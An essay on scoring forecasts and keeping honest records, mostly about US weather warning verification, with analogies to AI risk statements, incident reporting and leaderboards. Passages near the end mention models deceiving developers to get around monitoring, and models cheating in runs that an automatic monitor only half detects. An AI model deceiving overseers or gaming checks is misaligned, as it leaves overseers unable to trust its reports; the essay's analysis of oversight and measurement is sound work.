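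The Bureau lifted the ban in 1938 but issued very few tornado forecasts in the 1940s. District offices still doubted that the public would understand them, and rumours of tornadoes did bring some communities close to panic. In 1950 the Bureau's chief, Francis Reichelderfer, told staff to stop saying that the Bureau did not make tornado forecasts, but he warned in the same memo that such forecasts should have a "good probability of verification". Tornadoes are rare and hard to predict, so a forecaster who followed that advice would say nothing about a 10% chance of one, even though many people would want to know.

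Air force forecasters were more willing than the Weather Bureau to predict tornadoes. Two of them correctly forecast one at their Oklahoma base in March 1948, and public and congressional pressure then helped persuade the Bureau to set up its own severe weather unit in 1952. No verification score could have prompted that change, because nobody can score forecasts that an office declines to issue, except by counting every tornado as a miss.

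### The forecaster's dilemma

Public pressure can also reward exaggeration. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) observes that people often evaluate forecasts only after a disaster. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press celebrated the economists who had predicted it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, prosecutors put six scientists and a government official on trial for failing to warn the public. In 2012, a court sentenced each to six years in prison. The scientists were acquitted three years later, but the official's conviction stood, with a shorter sentence.

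If people look only at the disasters, the best strategy is to predict disaster all the time. Here is an invented example with 1,000 days, ten of which bring a destructive flood. A careful forecaster gives a 30% chance on 20 days, six of which bring floods, and 0.4% on the other 980, four of which do. An alarmist says 90% every day. The table shows their average Brier scores, where lower is better:

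| Forecaster | The ten flood days | All 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.69 | 0.008 |
| Always says 1% | 0.98 | 0.010 |
| Always says 90% | 0.01 | 0.80 |

If only the days when it flooded are considered, a forecaster who exaggerates the risk looks better than a careful one. The Brier score is proper, but it loses that property when someone chooses the cases by their outcomes.

Lerch and colleagues show the same effect in a simulation in which forecasters can predict only a third of the variation. The perfect forecaster, who knows everything that anyone could know in advance, has an average squared error of 0.67 over all cases. An "extremist", who always adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast, has an error of 6.96. But in the cases with the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12 for the perfect forecaster.

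They advise against sorting cases by what happened. It is safe to sort them by the forecast instead. In the flood example, floods came on 30% of the days when the careful forecaster gave a 30% chance, but on 1% of the days when the alarmist gave a 90% chance. An evaluator who cares most about extremes can also use a weighted proper score. For rainfall, this could mean adding up Brier scores for many thresholds (more than 10 mm, more than 50 mm and so on), with more weight on the high ones, while still counting every day. Lerch and colleagues see no obvious remedy of this kind for forecasts that give a single number without probabilities.

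The dilemma also applies in reverse, because someone who always says the risk is zero gets a perfect score on the 990 days without a flood. Developers who call their models safe are in a similar position as long as no catastrophe occurs. If one occurs, people will probably celebrate whoever predicted it most loudly, even if that person had predicted it every year.

### "Low" and "plausible" in AI risk statements

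Developers and evaluators often describe AI risk in terms closer to "destructive local storms" than to "20%". In 2026, Anthropic and METR agreed that the risk of that July's models causing a catastrophe by speeding up AI research was low. By itself, "low" is compatible with almost any outcome. Suppose one reader takes it to mean a 0.1% chance of catastrophe in a year and another takes it to mean 5%. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 99.9% on the first reading and 95% on the second, so it hardly helps anyone choose between them. A catastrophe would discredit the rating for most people, but its defenders could still say that unlikely things sometimes happen.

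The word "low" can also hide a disagreement. If Anthropic privately put the probability at 0.1% and METR put it at 5%, their estimates would differ by a factor of fifty, yet both could honestly call it "low".

METR also thought it "plausible" that the same models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If better evidence later showed that they had fallen well short, METR could reasonably reply that the crossing had been plausible on the evidence available in July. The statement was still useful because readers learned from it that an informed outsider was not convinced, but nobody could use it to build a record of how good METR's judgement is.

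METR's 2025 forecast about the successors to GPT-5 was somewhat better, because METR named the dangers and later returned to the forecast. But METR did not specify how unlikely the risks were or how much development counted as incremental.

The people who wrote these statements may have believed exactly what they wrote, and none of this shows that they were hedging in Murphy's sense. But vague words make hedging easy and almost impossible to detect, and both developers and evaluators have reasons to hedge. A developer has a product to sell, and an evaluator may depend on the developer for access to the next model. Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes Murphy's view that leaving uncertainty out of a forecast is "an extreme form of inconsistency". A risk rating in words conveys some uncertainty, but readers have to guess how much.

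### Probabilities with resolution dates

A forecast can be scored if it gives a probability for a defined event, sets a date, and names who will decide whether the event happened. For example, a developer could give a 10% chance that an outside tester will find a general way around a particular model's cyber safeguards by 30 June 2027. One such forecast is little evidence of the developer's accuracy, but a few dozen can reveal large errors. If a developer gave a 10% chance to each of 50 unrelated events and 15 happened, the forecasts were very likely too low, because 15 or more would happen less than once in 10,000 times if the 10% figures were right.

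This does not work for catastrophes, because there are too few. If the true risk were 5% a year, it would take 59 years without a catastrophe before the record became surprising (less than 5% likely). If the risk were 1% a year, it would take 299 years. AI systems change far too quickly for anyone to wait that long.

Evaluators can instead score forecasts of more frequent events, such as broken safeguards, serious incidents or the next model's result on a dangerous-capability test. A good record on these would make a forecaster more credible, but the same forecaster may still be poor at judging rare events. The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts, for example, were reliable at probabilities from 40% to 90% but badly wrong at 20%.

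People also object that a figure such as 2% suggests a precision that nobody has. This is true of many risk estimates, but replacing the number with "low" only makes the imprecision harder to see. Forecasters can instead use coarse steps or ranges. The Weather Channel used steps of ten percentage points, and for rare AI risks the steps could be 0.1%, 1% and 10%. A developer who chose "between 0.1% and 1%" would admit a lot of uncertainty but still rule out 5%.

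Legal exposure is a more serious objection. If a company writes that its product has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and then releases it, the families of any victims will use that sentence against it in court, so its lawyers will prefer to write "low". The L'Aquila case suggests that vague wording gives limited protection, because the prosecutors objected to the absence of a warning. But one Italian criminal trial is weak evidence about how courts would treat an AI company, and a company may reasonably expect a published number to weaken its legal position.

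Murphy and Winkler's advice to forecasters suggests a compromise in which developers and evaluators write down probabilities first, translate them into words for publication, and leave the dated numbers with an outside body until the outcomes are known. A court could still order the numbers disclosed, so this would reduce the legal risk but not remove it. It also would not stop a developer who believes 5% from writing 0.5%. Detecting this from the record would take longer than a lifetime for a catastrophe, but the understatement would become obvious fairly soon for events that happen several times a year.

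## Recording what happened

Nobody can score a probability forecast for a given date unless someone reliable records whether the event happened. Instruments do most of the recording for temperature and rainfall. But a severe thunderstorm can easily pass between weather stations, so the US National Weather Service depends on people to report large hail and damaging wind. The offices that collect these reports also issue the warnings.

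### From a warning to a score

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *NWS's Verification System for Severe and Hazardous Weather Forecasting Needs Modernization* (1998) describes the procedure used in the 1990s. When radar showed a dangerous storm, forecasters at the local office telephoned spotters, police, emergency managers and amateur radio operators. They also took calls from anyone who rang, and noted the time, the place and what the caller had seen. If the storm looked severe enough, they issued a warning for the county. Within 24 hours of the storm, they made more calls to any county with a warning but no report.

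A meteorologist at the office then turned the call logs, newspaper clippings and other evidence into an official list of events. The office had 60 days from the end of the month to send the list to headquarters, where a computer program matched it with a separate list of warnings. The program calculated the probability of detection, the false alarm ratio and the lead time, the number of minutes between a warning and the event. The government also published the events in *Storm Data*, the country's official record of severe weather.

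A single event in the county was enough to verify a warning. The event could be a tornado, hail at least three-quarters of an inch across, a gust of 50 knots (58 mph), or damage that implied such a gust.

Routine verification of these warnings began in 1979 at the National Severe Storms Forecast Center in Kansas City, where staff retyped what the local offices sent in. *Methodology of the United States National Weather Service Warning Product Verification* (MacAloney, 2004) says verification moved to headquarters in 1995 and a more automated system started in 1996. The inspector general dates the move to January 1996. By 2004 headquarters was collecting warnings directly from the service's network. It rejected any that broke the formatting rules, and a storm that struck during a rejected warning counted as a miss unless the office sent a correction. Local offices therefore had little control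 over the list of warnings, though they still wrote the list of events.

### What the extra calls do to the scores

Telephoning a county that had a warning but no report is a sensible way to find storms that nobody reported, but few offices looked as hard in counties without a warning. All 105 offices that answered the inspector general's questionnaire made calls to find damage and check its timing. When asked how they found events they had not warned of, 70 mentioned spotters' reports and 59 mentioned newspaper clippings, but only ten mentioned phoning to ask for reports. Eleven said they did the same as for warnings.

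In an invented example, an office issues 100 warnings in a year, and severe storms follow 60 of them. Another 20 severe storms strike without a warning. People report half of all severe storms unprompted, and calls uncover 80% of the rest.

| Evidence the office collects | Verified warnings | Recorded misses | False alarm ratio | Probability of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted reports only | 30 | 10 | 70% | 75% |
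| Also calls warned counties | 54 | 10 | 46% | 84% |
| Also calls all other counties | 54 | 18 | 46% | 75% |
| Complete record | 60 | 20 | 40% | 75% |

Every storm the office found was real, and the calls made the false alarm ratio much more accurate. But they also raised the probability of detection from 75% to 84%, though the forecasters had done no better, because the office had searched for storms that would count as hits and hardly at all for misses.

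Calls can also add severe weather to the record that never happened. Offices told the inspectors that, under pressure to verify warnings, they rang people and asked whether the hail was the size of a dime, which was roughly the size they needed. If such leading questions caused ten of the 40 ordinary storms in the example to be recorded as severe, the office would count 64 verified warnings, more than the 60 it deserved.

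The search for evidence also changed the historical record. Hales (1987), a meteorologist at the Kansas City centre, found that reports of severe weather doubled once warning verification began. Reports of hail just over the minimum size rose so quickly in the 1980s that they became the most common kind of report. Some of the later growth probably came from better radar and more spotters. Anyone who assumed the record reflected only the weather would conclude that American storms had changed.

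Several reports of one storm can also raise the score. One report of a warned storm adds one hit to the statistics and seven reports add seven, according to NSSL, the government's severe storms laboratory. The service filters out reports within 10 miles and 15 minutes of each other, but an office can still try to find one report for each 10-mile, 15-minute window.

Missing reports can also make an office's warnings look better than they were. In another example from NSSL, a storm becomes severe ten minutes after the warning, but the first report describes conditions 25 minutes after it. The official lead time is then 25 minutes, although people at the front of the storm had only ten.

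Mostly, though, missing reports make warnings look worse than they were. According to the North Dakota Department of Water Resources (2014), 9,908 of the previous year's 18,550 severe thunderstorm and tornado warnings were verified, and 46.6% were not. The true share of false alarms must have been lower, because some severe storms pass through places where nobody sees or reports them. In the inspector general's survey, 85 offices said low population limited how many warnings they could verify.

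### The 1998 review

The inspectors sent their questionnaire to all 115 local offices. On average, the offices estimated that they verified 48% of their warnings by making calls and 37% through calls they received. The first figure ranged from zero to 95% across offices, so differences between their scores may partly reflect how much time staff spent making calls.

Often the same person issued a warning and then gathered the evidence for it. The offices gave these estimates of how many of their warnings this applied to:

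| Share of warnings | Offices |
|---|---|
| 0–10% | 33 |
| 11–20% | 38 |
| 21–40% | 25 |
| More than 40% | 9 |

Five offices considered this a problem, 68 did not, and the rest gave no answer. The inspectors, however, thought it created at least the appearance of a conflict of interest.

Many staff also told the inspectors that they knew of other offices "fudging" the times of events. If a spotter reports hail at 4:10 and the forecaster issues a warning at 4:14, the hail counts as a miss because it came before the warning. Recording it five minutes later would make it a hit. The inspectors compared the warnings and preliminary storm reports of four offices for June 1996 with the published record, and most of the times matched. They found no evidence that anyone had deliberately altered data to improve scores, although their interviews led them to believe that some times were changed. The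 comparison was a weak test because forecasters often wrote times on scraps of paper during a storm and threw them away later, so a change made before the time reached the log would leave no trace.

Even records kept honestly were hard to check. Some offices estimated that 10% to 50% of their incoming calls had no name or spotter number, so nobody could contact the caller again. Headquarters let offices revise their monthly lists and overwrote the old entries without recording what had changed.

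The inspectors still judged the scores to be valid measures "for the most part". They pointed out that the probability of detection for severe storms had risen from 65% in 1990 to 82% in 1996, while the service was installing new radars. The radars very likely helped. But over the previous three to five years, 52 offices had made new efforts to recruit spotters and 13 had begun calling more aggressively for reports. Recruiting spotters should uncover both hits and misses, while calling more aggressively could uncover mainly hits. We therefore can't tell from the published scores how much of the rise came from better forecasting and how much from a more thorough search for reports.

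The report recommended that offices:

- record the source of every report, and compare its timing with radar;
- distinguish measured from estimated gusts, and verify hail warnings only with measured hail;
- name the forecaster who collected the evidence, and arrange an outside check when that person had also issued the warning;
- send some of their data to outsiders, such as university meteorologists, for review.

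It also asked headquarters to log every revision, and told the service to delete a sentence in its annual plan that promised the "highest possible reliability" of its data.

The service agreed to most of this. Because it thought staffing was too strained during severe storms, it opposed naming the person who collected the evidence and developing software to stop forecasters from verifying their own warnings. Strained staffing is a good reason to let forecasters verify their own warnings, but a weak reason not to record when they do.

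### The 2003 audit

The inspector general's office returned to the subject in *Improvements Needed in the Reporting of Performance Measures* (2003), an audit of the figures the service gave Congress. The auditors compared the paperwork for 20 tornadoes and 20 flash floods with the national database.

One office had entered the wrong time for a tornado, which gave it a lead time of ten minutes when the true lead time was zero. This raised its average for the year from zero to 2.5 minutes. Another office had recorded a flash flood five minutes late. A third had matched a single flood to two earlier warnings, with lead times of 4 and 179 minutes, when the true lead time was zero. All three timing errors made the office's record look better, but three cases are too few to show a pattern. The auditors also found that four of the 20 events recorded as flash floods were ordinary floods, which don't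 belong in the statistics.

None of these errors had much effect on the national results, but a decision at headquarters had more. One employee had been checking the offices' data by hand until the volume became too great, and the service suspended the checks in December 2001. A month later it introduced an automatic check for coding and formatting errors in warnings. It decided against using a second automatic check, which screened out inappropriate data, and applied it only after the auditors raised the matter. That check reduced the average lead time for flash floods, which had been 46 minutes the year before, by four minutes.

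The auditors suggested either independent spot checks of the paperwork or a signed statement from the head of each office that its data were accurate. The service objected that the sample was too small and unrepresentative to reveal a weakness in its controls. The auditors answered that they had described the tornado error as an exception and had not generalized from it to other tornadoes. The service still promised to develop a process for spot checks.

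### Edwards's criticism and estimated winds

Roger Edwards, who retired after 35 years as a forecaster and researcher at the service, thinks the basic problem remains. In *Independent Review Needed for Weather Disasters and Warning Verification* (2026), he describes a "fox-guarding-henhouse" system that is open to padding and inflation. He adds that over 90% of the evidence for thunderstorm winds consists of estimates, and that these are too high.

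In support, he cites a peer-reviewed paper he led, *Reliability and Climatological Impacts of Convective Wind Estimations* (Edwards, Allen and Carbin, 2018), which analyses 150,423 reports of severe thunderstorm wind from 2006 to 2015. Of these, 135,240 (89.9%) were estimates, so "over 90%" is a slight exaggeration unless the share has since risen.

The record contains 54,229 estimates of exactly 50 knots, the minimum for a severe gust, but only 366 of 51 knots. Nothing in the atmosphere could produce such a drop. It comes partly from people's preference for round numbers and partly from the service's policy. Offices have to give a wind speed for every report of wind damage, even if nobody felt or measured the wind, and 50 knots is the obvious choice. The inspector general had already objected to this in 1998. As a result, a fallen tree enters the national record as a severe gust, though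 the invented speed does not necessarily change a warning's score, because damage alone can verify a warning.

The main evidence that the estimates are too high is an experiment in which 76 people stood in a wind chamber and guessed the wind speed. They judged a 60 mph wind to be 75 mph, or 1.25 times its true speed. If every estimate in the record were inflated by the same factor, only 7% would still count as severe after correction. But the chamber had no thunder, hail or sudden gusts, and the correction makes sense only for estimates by people who felt the wind. Nobody knows how many of the 135,240 estimates were made that way and how many were based on damage. Edwards and colleagues also found that trained spotters were relatively accurate, while members of the public, storm chasers and the service's own employees tended to overestimate.

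The paper's best evidence of uneven record-keeping is geographical. South Carolina had 78 estimated gusts for every measured one, while Utah and Nevada had three or four measured gusts for every estimate. Differences in measuring stations and climate explain part of this. But the mix of sources, such as police, newspapers and emergency call centres, often changed abruptly at the boundary between two offices' areas, and weather would not cause that. The paper concludes that the need to verify warnings has apparently influenced the record, especially in the Southeast. It adds that nobody can calculate how much, because offices do not document why they enter or leave out a report. The paper therefore strongly supports Edwards's complaint about data quality, but it does not show how much offices inflate their scores.

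### The case for leaving it to the offices

The arguments for the present arrangement are local knowledge, cost and central checks. Forecasters already need reports during a storm to decide whether to issue or extend a warning, and they know whom to call. Staff feared that a second team of independent verifiers would confuse the public, because both groups would call people about the same hail. Regional managers said they had too few people to authenticate thousands of events.

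The inspectors accepted these points in 1998. They thought an outside reviewer would be ideal but prohibitively expensive. They gave no figure for the cost, and their own survey suggested that verification took the equivalent of only about 20 full-time jobs in a service of about 5,300 people. But most of that work fell in the busy storm season, and outsiders without local contacts would probably need longer.

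Central checks are useful against mistakes such as a damage figure of $50 million that should have been $500,000. They can't reveal a call that an office never made to an unwarned county. Checking a random sample of counties, with and without warnings, would deal with this more cheaply than checking everything again. When the inspectors asked whether sampling could replace the existing method, however, 51 offices said no and nine said yes. (Another 23 did not understand the question.)

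Researchers have shown that reports can be collected separately. *The Severe Hazards Analysis and Verification Experiment* describes a project that gathered its own reports of hail, wind and flash floods. For the storms it studied, the project obtained a report for every few tens of square kilometres and every one to five minutes. *Storm Data* typically has one for every few thousand square kilometres and every 30 to 60 minutes. The project also recorded storms that were not severe, which a list of severe events leaves out.

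### The proposed National Weather Safety Board

Edwards supports a bill before the U.S. Congress, the *National Weather Safety Board Act* (2026), which would create an independent board to investigate weather disasters. The board would have at least seven members and the power to subpoena evidence. Congressman Eric Sorensen introduced the bill in March 2026, and his office says the board would also publish its findings and track whether agencies followed its recommendations.

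The board would do little about routine verification, because the bill gives it no duty to check ordinary warnings. It could investigate only declared major disasters and events with heavy casualties, such as ten deaths or 100 injuries. The bill's list of severe weather includes tornadoes, floods and hurricanes but leaves out thunderstorm wind and hail, where the evidence is weakest. The head of NOAA, which runs the service, would help draw up the list of candidates for the board, and the board would close after five years. Edwards acknowledges that better verification may need a separate law.

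In June 2026, FYI's tracking page for the bill, *National Weather Safety Board Act* (2026), listed one Republican and one Democratic co-sponsor and no action since the bill's introduction. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

### Who records AI incidents

AI has no equivalent of *Storm Data*, but some state laws now require developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

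California's law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

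The first three require actual harm. The theft of a model's weights would fall outside the definition if the thief had not yet used them, even though a developer's forecast that the weights were secure would have been wrong. The fourth covers some near misses, but someone has to judge whether the deception showed a "materially" greater risk.

In practice the developer makes that judgement first. Members of the public can also report incidents to California, but they seldom know what happened inside a company. The state can review the reports it receives, but it usually depends on the developer to notice an incident, decide that it qualifies and report it. A shorter deadline doesn't change this, because the reporting period begins only when the developer knows about the incident.

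A developer's incentive is also simpler than a weather office's. A weather office gains from finding severe storms where it issued warnings and from overlooking them elsewhere. A developer that has called its model safe always gains from finding no incidents, just as a weather office gains from finding no severe storms in a county where it issued no warning.

Outsiders will have trouble using the state's record to check developers' claims. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and provides for an anonymised, aggregated annual summary starting in 2027. A reader of the summary could learn that several models had deceived their developers, but not which ones. *Storm Data*, by contrast, gives the place and time of each event, so anybody can compare the events with the warnings.

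Voluntary databases are more open. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and its editors decide which ones qualify. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically picks out possible incidents from news coverage. Both are useful for harms that become public, such as fraud with a cloned voice, but they rarely include incidents inside a laboratory. Their totals also depend on how interested journalists are in AI. A rise in recorded incidents may reflect a real increase in harm or only an increase in reporting, as with the doubling of storm reports after 1979.

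The fullest evidence of what models did is in their developers' own logs. Nobody can read all of these logs, so developers use automatic monitors to pick out suspicious cases. The invented detector from earlier in this history flagged 30 of 1,000 runs and caught ten of the 20 in which a model cheated. If staff read only the flagged runs, they will record ten incidents and conclude that the detector caught every one, when its probability of detection is 50%. To discover this, they would have to read some of the 970 runs that it did not flag. A random sample of 300 would contain about three of the ten missed cases.

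Developers who search harder for incidents will also look worse. If two companies each have 20 incidents, and one finds 90% of them while the other finds 30%, the first will report 18 and the second six. Developers should therefore report how much activity they monitored and how many unflagged cases their staff read, along with the number of incidents. An auditor could check both figures against the logs.

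For some incidents, the developer has no log to search. People can run open-weight models on their own computers, where the developer can't see what happens, and a customer who builds a product on a model may keep the records of its failures private. In these cases, forecasts about things that outsiders can test themselves are much easier to score.

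## Publishing scores and setting targets

A weather service that has recorded what happened still has to decide which of its scores to publish. If it chose new ones each year, it could always find a few that had improved. The better services publish the same scores every year, even when they have worsened, and US law requires some of these scores to be published.

### The annual hurricane report

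The National Hurricane Center, part of the National Weather Service, keeps annual reports going back to 1968 on its *Forecast verification* pages. The latest is *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). Every six hours during a storm, forecasters predict its position and strongest winds at eight points from 12 hours to five days ahead. After the season, the Center compares each prediction with the "best track", its reconstruction of where the storm went and how strong it was. The track error is the distance between the predicted and best-track positions.

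The baseline for track forecasts is a simple model called CLIPER5, short for climatology and persistence. It uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, but not the present state of the atmosphere. The official forecasts' skill is the percentage by which their error is smaller than CLIPER5's.

In 2025 the average Atlantic track error ranged from 20 nautical miles at 12 hours to 162 at five days, and skill peaked at 72% around two days ahead. The errors were below the average of the previous five years at every lead time, and 14% below it at four days. Comparing them with the errors of CLIPER5, a baseline model, helps show how much of the improvement came from easier storms. CLIPER5's errors were up to 8% smaller than usual at short lead times, so the storms were a little easier to predict. At four and five days its errors were up to 4% larger, so the official forecasts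 seem to have done better even though the storms were harder to predict.

Critics have argued that CLIPER5 is a poor guide to forecast difficulty. An unpublished study by the Center found that, from 1990 to 2009, CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the variation in yearly official errors for one-day forecasts, but only 23% for five-day forecasts. The comparison with CLIPER5 is therefore fairly informative for short-range forecasts and much less so for longer ones.

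Cangialosi and colleagues also report what went badly. Errors in wind strength were above the five-year average, particularly when hurricanes strengthened very fast. Track forecasts tended to fall too far to the northeast, and a Google DeepMind model slightly beat the official forecasts up to three days ahead. Cangialosi and Martinez (2025) had reported in *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season* that the Center set accuracy records at every range in 2024. Cangialosi and colleagues report that it set none in the Atlantic in 2025.

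When a storm changes suddenly, forecasters at the National Hurricane Center issue a special advisory between the regular ones. Until 2005, according to the Center, the new forecast replaced the original in the record, which could have erased some of the worst errors. The Center now keeps the original and scores it. It also publishes the errors of individual Atlantic forecasts since 1970, so anyone can recalculate the averages.

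The main weakness is that the Center draws the best track itself. It deliberately smooths the track, so it may lie five or ten miles from where the storm was at a given hour. That gap matters for a 12-hour forecast, where the average error is 20 nautical miles, but hardly matters for a five-day forecast.

The Met Office, Britain's weather service, also publishes poor results. Its *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025* reports that seven-day forecasts of cyclone positions in the north-west Pacific were off by an average of 871 km, compared with 661 km over the previous five years.

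### ECMWF's headline scores

ECMWF chose two primary and six supplementary headline scores under its strategy for 2016 to 2025. Both primary scores are lead times. The first is how far ahead ECMWF can forecast the large pattern of highs and lows over the northern hemisphere before the correlation with the real pattern drops to 80%. Both patterns are measured as departures from the long-run average, so a forecaster gets no credit for knowing the climate. The second is how far ahead its probability forecasts of temperature about 1.5 km up keep a skill of at least 25%. That skill is calculated from a score that works like a Brier score added up over every possible temperature threshold.

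A lead time has an advantage over a percentage because it can keep increasing as long as forecasts improve. Once three-day forecasts are very good, their correlation levels off just below 100%, but the lead time at which correlation drops to 80% can still get longer.

Neither primary score describes weather that people on the ground would notice, and ECMWF checks both against analyses, which are estimates of the state of the atmosphere that depend partly on a forecasting model. The supplementary scores partly make up for this. They cover rainfall forecasts checked against weather stations, the position of tropical cyclones three days ahead, and the share of five-day temperature forecasts with large errors. The last score counts large errors that an average could hide.

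### Who requires the scores and who reads them

The Hurricane Center set up its verification pages in March 2005 because people kept asking how accurate its forecasts and models were, according to *Forecast verification*. ECMWF answers to its member states and asks them every year how they use its forecasts. Their replies include their own verification, so the states that read ECMWF's scores also check them.

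Outsiders can check forecasts before the official report comes out. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (November 2025) told Florida viewers about the researcher Brian McNoldy's running check of that season's forecasts. McNoldy found that the main American model's five-day track errors were the highest in 20 years, while the Center's official forecasts were still more accurate than their five-year average. Reporting both results was useful because the Center usually has a bad year when the model does.

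The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires federal agencies to set goals and report on them every year, so NOAA must publish scores for its tornado warnings. It puts them on a public dashboard and in its budget request, where Congress can compare them with the goals before deciding how much money to give the agency.

### The tornado-warning targets

In 2023 the Commerce Department's inspector general hired an outside organisation, the Institute for Defense Analyses, to evaluate tornado warnings. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*. The service has three goals, and since October 2007 it has calculated two of them by dividing each tornado's life into one-minute segments:

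| Measure | Calculation | Current goal | Result since fiscal 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection | Share of a tornado's segments inside a warning, averaged over all tornadoes | At least 72% | Consistently missed |
| Lead time | Minutes from the warning to each segment, with zero for unwarned segments, averaged in the same way | At least 13 minutes | Consistently missed |
| False alarm ratio | Share of warnings that no tornado followed | At most 71% | Met in 9 of 12 years |

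Forecasters can nearly always improve detection by warning more often, but they also raise more false alarms. In a hypothetical year, they give 50 storms a 60% chance of producing a tornado, 150 storms a 30% chance, 300 storms a 10% chance and 750 storms a 2% chance. The probabilities are exactly right, so there are 120 tornadoes.

| Lowest chance at which forecasters warn | Warnings | Tornadoes warned of | Probability of detection | False alarm ratio |
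|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 25% | 40% |
| 30% | 200 | 75 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 10% | 500 | 105 | 87.5% | 79% |
| 2% | 1,250 | 120 | 100% | 90% |

These forecasters can meet either goal but not both. Warning for only some of the 10% storms wouldn't be enough, because the false alarm ratio is already 72.5% by the time detection reaches 72%. To meet both goals, they would need better information about the storms. Publishing both measures at least lets readers see the choice an office made. If detection were the only goal, an office could get a perfect score by warning for every storm.

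Missing two goals out of three also sounds worse than it is, because the two misses largely reflect the same failure. An unwarned tornado counts as zero for both detection and lead time.

### Why detection fell after 2011

Detection and lead time both declined after fiscal 2011, and Bewley and colleagues could not establish why. The official lead time averaged about 8 minutes in 2017–2022, judging from the differences they give between two ways of calculating it.

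The explanation they take from the research literature is that forecasters became less willing to warn. After a tornado killed more than 150 people in Joplin, Missouri, in May 2011, the service put more emphasis on reducing false alarms, probably because it believed that too many of them had taught people to ignore warnings. Forecasters then issued fewer warnings, and more tornadoes struck without one. Meanwhile, the false alarm ratio improved slightly, which is good evidence for the explanation, because if forecasters had become worse at recognising dangerous storms, we would expect more false alarms as well as more misses. Harold Brooks and James Correia, whose 2018 study is the main source for this account, also noted that the service shortened its standard warnings in 2012, which would by itself reduce lead times.

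Average lead time also depends on the type of tornado. For the strongest 3% of tornadoes on record, the service has met its lead-time goal since 2008. Long-lived tornadoes also raise the average. If a warning comes 8 minutes before touchdown, a tornado that lasts ten minutes gets an official lead time of 13 minutes and meets the goal, while one that lasts two minutes gets 9. The spring of 2011 brought unusually many violent, long-lived tornadoes, so some decline was likely afterwards whatever forecasters did, but that one spring can't explain more than a decade of missed goals.

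A change in counting is the weakest explanation. The service did change its method, but in October 2007, well before the decline.

### A lead time with the wrong definition

The new method caused a different problem, because the published definition of lead time did not change with it. The public dashboard and every budget submission since fiscal 2008 still described lead time as the minutes between the warning and the start of the tornado. In December 2022, a tornado near Dallas was on the ground for 16 minutes, and the warning came seven minutes after it touched down. The lead time was zero by the published definition, but the official figure was 2.65 minutes because people further along the track got some notice.

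Both definitions are reasonable. The old one shows whether forecasters anticipated the tornado, while the new one is closer to what a person along its path experienced. But the new method has produced scores about 12% higher since 2017, so anyone who relied on the published definition thought the service was doing better than it was. The service tracked both figures internally, and NOAA agreed to correct the definition.

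None of the three goals measures deaths, although Congress passed a law in 2017 to reduce deaths and economic losses from tornadoes. Bewley and colleagues recommended official measures of both. NOAA only partly agreed, replying that fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone and that half of the deadly ones kill a single person. A yearly death toll would therefore depend mostly on whether a few violent tornadoes happened to hit towns. NOAA offered to test a measure internally and suggested dividing deaths by the number of tornadoes or the total length of their tracks. This seems worth doing over five or ten years at a time, but a single year's figure would be of very little use.

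### Private tests on an AI leaderboard

AI developers have no equivalent duty to publish the same scores every year. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

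Testing many versions and releasing the one with the highest score raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose each version's score has a random error of about 10 points. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions will then score about 20 points too high on average. A company that chooses and releases a version because it really is better has done nothing wrong. But readers can't tell from a single published score how much of the lead is luck, and new votes after the release correct the error only gradually.

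Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data from the site and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. In their experiment, training on such data raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

The site's operators replied that every company could submit models for testing, and that one company's decision to submit more did not make the process unfair to the others. They saw no sense in showing scores for unreleased models that the public couldn't try. They also pointed out that the related test used an AI judge instead of human voters, which is a fair objection and weakens the claim about training data. Their first argument is less convincing, because even if every company has equal access to private testing, readers still don't know how many attempts preceded a score. Singh and colleagues wanted the site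 to limit private versions and stop companies from withdrawing scores, which would have done for the leaderboard roughly what the 2005 rule did for hurricane forecasts.

The operators tightened their rules in April 2025, after Meta took second place with a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. The version people could download was different and ranked far lower. Since then, developers have begun to publish some results as a series, including unflattering ones. OpenAI published the most important example so far in November 2026.

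### Perplexity as a limit on AI

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. It is another form of the logarithmic score, averaged over tokens. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Developers also call log-perplexity "pretraining loss", because pretraining, the first stage of training, reduces it.

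In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed log-perplexity as a shared measure and published OpenAI's results for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private set of the company's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), of METR, calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

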